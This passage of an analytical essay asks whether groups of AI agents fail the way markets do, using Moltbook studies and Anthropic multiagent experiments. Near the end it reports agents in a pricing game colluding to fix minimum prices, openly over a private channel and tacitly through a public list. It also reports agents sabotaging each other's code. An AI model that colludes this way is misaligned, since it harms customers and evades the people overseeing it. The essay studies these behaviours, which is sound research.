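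Agents left in large numbers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7 per cent had stopped. But the site carried on, and by mid-June other researchers had collected 13.5 million posts and comments from about 180,000 agents.

One reason is that Moltbook's agents hardly depended on each other. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms, and 91.4 per cent of those who started a discussion never returned to it. An agent can post whether or not anyone replies, so one agent's departure makes no extra work for the rest. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did find that agents respond strongly to social rewards and enforce their communities' norms, but an agent can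 adapt to its audience without relying on any particular member.

The closest event to a sudden exit was a security breach that took the site offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February. The restart cancelled every agent's login, so an agent could return only if its owner noticed and logged it in again. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li treats this as a natural experiment. To measure how regularly each agent posts, Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Li classifies agents below 0.5 as running on their own schedule and those above 1.0 as prompted by people.

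According to Li, agents with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours after the restart. This makes sense if attentive owners logged their agents in first. But Li also writes that scheduled agents needed no manual login and resumed before their owners did, which contradicts the paper's own account of the reset.

The shutdown can also distort the measure. An agent that posted exactly every four hours throughout the two-week study, except during the shutdown, would have 72 gaps of four hours and one of 48, which gives a score of about 1.1. Unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown, this agent would count as prompted by a person despite its regular schedule.

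That also affects Li's most striking figure, which is that 474 of the 629 agents that looked regular early in the study posted nothing in its later days. If the shutdown made long-lived agents look irregular, the "regular" agents would mostly be ones that had posted only before it or only after it, so many would have been short-lived anyway. Li thinks many were experiments that their owners abandoned. Either way, the figure is weak evidence that some agents left because others had.

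Two other findings don't depend on that score. The share of posts that were promotional rose from 21 per cent at the site's busiest time before the shutdown to 28 per cent after it, so owners with something to sell may have been quicker to return. The breach also revealed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Dozens of agents could vanish when one owner lost interest, so a count of lost agents would greatly overstate how many owners had decided to leave.

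Moltbook's operators could change all agents' behaviour at once, because agents regularly download a list of instructions from the site and carry them out. After the operators redesigned this list in early March, daily posts halved. A sudden drop in activity can have one common cause, without any agent reacting to another's exit. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents responded immediately to firm limits but ignored advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step on the list. A waiting period between transfers would presumably also work better as a firm limit than as a recommendation.

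### Owners who gradually stop paying attention

Supervisors can also leave gradually, over weeks. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied Moltbook agents' posts were from January to June. On its scale, identical texts score 0 and unrelated posts by two Reddit users score about 0.89. Posts by the same agent in the same week averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user. Agents' scores fell by about 0.013 a week during their first four weeks, while Reddit users' scores did not fall. Agents also became slightly more like each other.

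The researchers then interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out why some agents stayed varied. Owners of varied agents differed from other owners in what they changed rather than how often. Of these owners, 39 per cent had most recently adjusted the agent's model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6 per cent of owners whose agents were less varied. They also cared more about originality. So an owner who checks in every day without adding anything new may not do much to stop an agent from becoming less varied.

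The study is observational, and owners who enjoy novelty may choose different models or topics from the start. The Reddit comparison is still valuable because such comparisons are rare. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which examined 15 days of Moltbook posts, names the lack of a human baseline as the biggest gap in its evidence. It is plausible that agents with inattentive owners would be more likely to leave together, since agents that become more alike have fewer differences that could lead them to different decisions, but nobody has shown this.

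### When an exit helps those who stay

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which agents worked together without people. In one, agents managed jobs for a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get its own jobs accepted by sending requests about 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, roughly one in 20,000. This system ran into trouble because too many participants stayed, and every agent that gave up would have made room for the others.

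In another experiment, Anthropic instructed three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first, and they soon began undoing each other's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several models, for four hours at a time. In some runs, the conflict ended because all but one of the agents refused to continue. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or did not end. In many of the truces, the agents asked for a person to step in.

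Agents that compete for a scarce resource therefore tend to benefit when others leave, while those that need others to accept their work tend to lose out. Many real systems involve both effects. If half the agents in a delivery network stopped, the rest would have more road space but fewer drivers to accept their work.

Larger groups produced more of the busy but fruitless activity seen in the storage example. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to write a computer game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Newer models completed most, though some did so mainly by keeping to their own files. This independence prevented conflict and would also limit the damage if one agent left. None of the games was much good or ran at a playable speed, and the agents had no player to tell them so.

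Anthropic told these agents to work together, but agents can also start acting as a group without being told to. In a pricing game, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

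### People who spread panic and agents that restart

People often don't have the steadying influence that the argument from markets can suggest. In 2010, supervisors kept many firms' trading systems switched off. On Moltbook, Li traced most of the alarming posts that made headlines, including manifestos against humanity, to accounts that showed signs of human prompting. The manifestos fell from 0.43 per cent of posts before the breach to 0.06 per cent after the restart, when owners had to log their agents in again. Interest in manifestos may just have faded, and Li's test for human prompting has the flaw described above. Still, this evidence doesn't suggest that keeping more people in a network would necessarily calm it.

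A company can also replace a failed agent in seconds by starting another copy, whereas a trading firm that has lost its capital can't return that quickly. The ten agents sharing 90 tasks would then be back at full strength before any others were overloaded. This is probably the best reason to expect other groups of agents to be sturdier than markets.

Starting a new agent to replace one that left works only if the software is what's missing. A new agent can't replace a depot manager's refrigerator or a hospital's legal responsibility for its medicines. It may also need a login, a budget or permission from someone who isn't there, as on Moltbook after the shutdown. And a copy tends to repeat the original's decision. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents on the same model independently gave their branch of the code the same name. If an agent turned down a task because its instructions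 made the job look too risky, 30 copies with the same instructions might well turn it down too.

The table compares features of financial markets with what is known about other groups of agents.

| Feature of financial markets | Does it carry over? | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants need somebody to take things from them | Yes, for delegated work and physical goods; hardly at all on Moltbook | Andon Labs' cafés need staff; Moltbook agents can post without replies |
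| Each participant can take only so much | Yes, where agents share staff, storage or computing capacity | The overloaded job system |
| High activity can hide a lack of results | Yes | Unfinished code changes; overnight messages in Project Vend |
| Many participants act alike at once | Yes | Shared models, and Moltbook's central instructions |
| A fall in price attracts new buyers | Not automatically | Middlemen's fees can leave less for whoever does the work |
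| One price links everybody | Mostly not | Agents affect each other only where they need the same people or resources |
| One exit makes the next more likely | Untested | No study separates this from a common cause |
| Participants return slowly after stress | Untested | Moltbook's shutdown is suggestive, but its cause was technical |
| Remaining agents behave differently once people suddenly leave | Untested | No study removed people at random and kept a comparison group |

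Researchers could test the last three in Magentic Marketplace, which Bansal and colleagues designed so that people can take part. They could limit each business to a few orders at a time, let people run some of the businesses, and disconnect half of those people at a random moment in half of the runs. If business agents stopped accepting orders sooner in those runs than in the others, the people's departure would be the cause. Reconnecting the people an hour later would show how quickly the agents came back.
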